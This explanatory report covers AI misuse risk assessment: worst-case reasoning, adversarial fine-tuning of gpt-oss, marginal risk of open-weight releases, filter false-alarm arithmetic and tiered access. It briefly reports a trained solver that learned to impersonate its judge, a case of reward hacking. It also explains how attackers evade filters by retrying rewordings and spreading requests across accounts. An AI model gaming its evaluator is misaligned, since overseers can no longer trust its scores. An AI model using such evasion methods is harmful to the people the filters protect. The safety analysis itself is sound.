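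Researchers who want a general solution don't have to believe that the threat they assume is likely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private from that eavesdropper will also work when nobody is listening. The Alignment Research Center searches for counterexamples for a similar reason. If the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve, researchers have to relax it.

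Shlegeris also mentions a more modest reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, that people's plans tend to be too optimistic. That justifies making an estimate somewhat more pessimistic, but not replacing it with the worst case.

### Why effort can matter more in harder worlds

Nobody knows how hard it will be to align advanced AI. Shlegeris suggests treating the chance of success as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between progress and difficulty:

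P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(progress − difficulty))).

The slope of this curve is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. A little progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. For example, a tenth of a unit of progress raises a 50% chance to 52.5%, but a 1% chance only to 1.1%.

It can make sense to work on a situation one considers unlikely, because progress there may raise the overall chance of success more. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% probability that the problem is easy, with a 99% chance of success, and a 10% probability that it is hard, with a 50% chance of success. For each small unit of progress, a project that helps only in the easy case raises the overall chance of success by 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. A project that helps only in the hard case raises it by 0.1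 × 0.25 = 0.025. The hard case is the better one to work on if its probability is above about 4%.

However, the argument favours cases with even odds rather than the worst ones. As Shlegeris points out, someone who expects failure should aim at worlds that are better than expected. The calculation also assumes that progress is equally easy in both cases. If hundreds of people already work on the hard case and have taken the best ideas, the easy case may be the better choice.

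The argument is also only about which situations to work on. It gives no reason to think that the hard case is likely, so a developer can't use it to justify a safeguard that helps only if the hard case is real. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to expect things to go badly from when to work on the situations in which they do.

### Why it matters how common harmful models are

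Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had mistakenly been reasoning about the training process as though it were an attacker. Training doesn't search for harmful systems the way a harmful AI system may search for ways past its developers. If a few harmful models could pass through training undetected, the risk depends on how common they are, not only on whether they exist.

Suppose training picks at random from 1,000 models that would all pass the developer's tests, and one of them is harmful. The developer has a 0.1% chance of getting that one. Adding a test that detects 90% of harmful models would reduce this to about 0.01%. If an opponent chose the model instead, the developer would get the harmful one every time unless the new test detected it. Evidence about how common harmful models are is therefore much less useful against an opponent than against bad luck.

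However, training searches for high scores, and will find harmful behaviour if that behaviour scores well, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to impersonate the judge. A developer can therefore rely on harmful models being rare only if harmful behaviour doesn't raise their scores. If it does, it is safer to assume that training will find the weakness.

### What a determined attacker could extract

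Companies that release AI systems also have to decide what misuse to plan for. This is especially difficult for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They point out that developers had usually reported how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which describes only the released version. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

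To imitate an attacker, researchers first rewarded a model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, but it remained as capable as before. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles.

The biology training raised scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Even so, the retrained model beat o3, an OpenAI model with unpublished weights, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The hacking training made little difference. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle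 to solve 75% of them.

This is good evidence about attackers who use those methods, but other methods might have extracted more from the model. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and their tools basic, and that an attacker could retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The model also dates from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

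### How much danger a release adds

An attacker who can't get one model may simply use another. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of their method:

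- Specify the threat.
- Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
- Analyse the defences that exist without them.
- Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
- Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They considered the risk from automated searching for software flaws low, but that judgement may no longer hold. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to carry out most of an attempt to break into about 30 organisations. Criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns by September 2026. But Claude is a closed model, so these attacks show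 that AI helps attackers, not how much an open model would add.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed both its absolute risk and the marginal risk it would add to existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did not reach High capability even after the company adversarially trained it, and that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. The marginal comparison was stricter than it had to be, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, and the other open models would probably have improved with it too.

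Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but small changes can add up. Suppose developers agree never to release a model that beats the best existing open model by more than 5 percentage points on a test of dangerous skills. If the best open model scores 30%, ten releases can raise that to 80% without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. A fixed ceiling would stop the gradual increase, although a developer who respects it might accomplish little if others don't.

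Marginal assessments also depend on comparing a model with the right alternative. If a closed model can write a working attack but its safeguards nearly always prevent it from doing so, most attackers don't have that option. Comparing an open model with what the closed model could do without safeguards then makes the open model look less dangerous than it is.

### Safeguards adopted before the danger was confirmed

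Both kinds of assessment can leave a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standards for deployment and security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before confirming that the model had the dangerous capability those standards are meant for. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, as having High capability in biology without having confirmed that it did.

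A developer doesn't need to assume the worst to justify adopting safeguards before confirming that a model is dangerous. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 200 units of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.5%, so waiting for confirmation would be a mistake in most cases. However, if the probability is only 0.1%, a developer who assumes the worst would still adopt the safeguards, even though they cost five times as much as they are expected to save.

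Precaution also has fewer drawbacks when the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with strict safeguards, study what they block, and relax them later. If it releases the model's weights with loose safeguards, it can't tighten them later for people who already have copies.

Anthropic later both tightened and relaxed its restrictions. In July 2026, it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which US export controls had forced it to withdraw. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted the controls. That figure covers only a known technique, and attackers have good reason to look for others.

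A month later, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the aim was to block fewer harmless requests, and that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Restrictions on research biology also apply to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's tests put the underlying model below the next risk tier, though it is more capable than its predecessor. The precaution was therefore narrower but still in place more than a year after it started.

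A developer who adopts a precaution without deciding what evidence would justify dropping it may keep it indefinitely, and this is probably common. It is easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't, and the question comes up again with each new model.

### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. The filter would block 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

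| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | About 50,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | About 9,950,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 527 is harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000.

The filter could still be worthwhile, but that depends heavily on an estimate of the average harm from the requests it stops. If each false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the company's users lose about $526 worth of time for each harmful request stopped. That loss is justified if the request could help someone start an epidemic, but not if it would produce a rude poem. Somebody who assumes that every harmful request leads to a catastrophe will accept almost any number of false alarms.

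The 95% figure can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If 20 rewordings of one request each have an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A project that needs ten separate answers is easier to catch. The attacker would need an average of 200 requests, and the filter would block 190 of them, which should draw attention to the account. Attackers can avoid that attention by spreading their requests over many accounts.

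A second, more careful check of the blocked requests can reduce false alarms. If this check also detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones it receives, about 500 harmless and 90 harmful requests remain blocked. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both flag the same alarming words, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

### What the safeguards cost in practice

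Zhang and colleagues tested a method that adds little computation. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to state whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation. With Claude Fable 5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

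In the example with 10 million requests, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 false alarms. That is too many for automatic blocking, but acceptable for deciding what to examine next. The detection rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss. Zhang and colleagues report that the method found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which suggests that its mistakes differ at least partly from theirs.

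The method adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more words. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the start. For example, a 50-word assessment adds 10% to the length of a 500-word answer and 1% to that of a 5,000-word answer.

Anthropic reports only relative figures for wrongly interrupted requests, so we can't tell what share of harmless requests its safeguards interrupt. Its biology safeguards interrupt harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often with Fable 5.1 than they did at Fable 5's launch. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell by the same proportion, from 0.5% to 0.075%, the filter would wrongly block about 7,500 requests instead of 50,000. The 85% figure excludes research in the life sciences, where interruptions are probably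 much more common.

The company also reports that its cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. Changing the rules can also make safeguards interrupt legitimate work less often, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

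Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has less restrictive safeguards, so comparing them measures the safeguards' effect more directly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic says only that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, and some of the gap could be chance. If the safeguards account for the whole gap, they reduce the number of tasks the model completes by about one-twelfth.

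When Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened in this test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the task. A user who triggers a false alarm therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. But an attacker also gets the older model's answer, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests came from the fallback model. Anthropic has to be comfortable with what that model can do for an attacker.

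### Removing hacking knowledge from an open model

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on a filter, because anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. The remaining option is to limit what the model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed its models getting better at hacking as it trained them for longer. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choice.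 Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, which all come from Moonshot:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one version to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker may be able to make up for this by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would reach 89% with four attempts and 94% with five. In reality, some tasks are harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this.

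The score also describes only the model as released, a limitation that Wallace and colleagues set out to avoid. Someone with enough money could train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar result from filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This could mean that filtering removes little, but they suggest it could also mean that an attacker would gain little by putting the material back.

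Whether the removal was worthwhile depends on the attacker. It helps somewhat against people who use the model unmodified and give up after a few failures. Against a well-funded group willing to retrain the model, a partial reduction probably achieves little, for the same reason that closing 19 of 20 gaps does.

The risk from the release also looks different in absolute and marginal terms. Solving 81% of such tasks shows a high level of ability for a model that anyone can download. But by Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model was already better at them, so the release added little to what attackers could get elsewhere. Kimi K3 had raised the level of openly available ability earlier in the year. The Decoder, a news site, reports that British and American government institutes found K3 better at offensive hacking than the best previous open-weight model they compared it with, though far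 behind the leading American models.

Maier reports that Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that open models shouldn't extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also says open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. That benefit is real, but the comparison with closed models is weak evidence of low marginal risk if safeguards stop most attackers from using the closed models' full abilities.

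Unlike a filter, the removal causes no false alarms. But defenders who want to test their own systems also get the weaker model, and Moonshot can't give them a stronger one without making it available to attackers. K3.1 Pro still programs well, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Measuring how much the removal reduced its ordinary programming ability would require the same score for the version trained without the removal.

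### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic can apply different safeguards to different users because it does not release its models' weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the same arrangement as for version 5.1. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos, which is the same model with safeguards that allow more of that work.

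This addresses the problem with the rain forecasts at the start of the report, where one cautious number had to serve people with different needs. A security company loses a lot when a filter interrupts its work, and it is less likely than an anonymous user to be planning an attack. A single filter would be either too strict for the company or too lenient for everyone else.

In the example with 10 million requests, suppose professionals account for 40,000 of the 50,000 false alarms, and vetted access removes the filter for half of their requests. False alarms fall to 30,000. If none of the harmful requests come from vetted users, the filter still stops 95. But if ten of them do, perhaps because someone has stolen an account, the filter stops only about 86. The company would then be accepting nine or ten more harmful requests to avoid 20,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if an average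 harmful request does less than about 2,100 times as much harm as a false alarm, or about $2,100 of harm at the dollar value used earlier.

People who misuse vetted access may be more skilled than average, which would make each harmful request more dangerous. Anthropic therefore keeps some protections for vetted users. In version 5.1, all safeguards outside their field still apply to biologists with vetted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

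The safeguards still burden legitimate users who can't get vetted access. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, only a set of organisations in the United States could use it. A security researcher elsewhere had the same harmless reasons for using it but was subject to the restrictions on Fable, which passes penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) to a weaker model. Faster vetting would reduce this burden without weakening the filter for anyone else, as long as the vetting remained good at turning attackers away.
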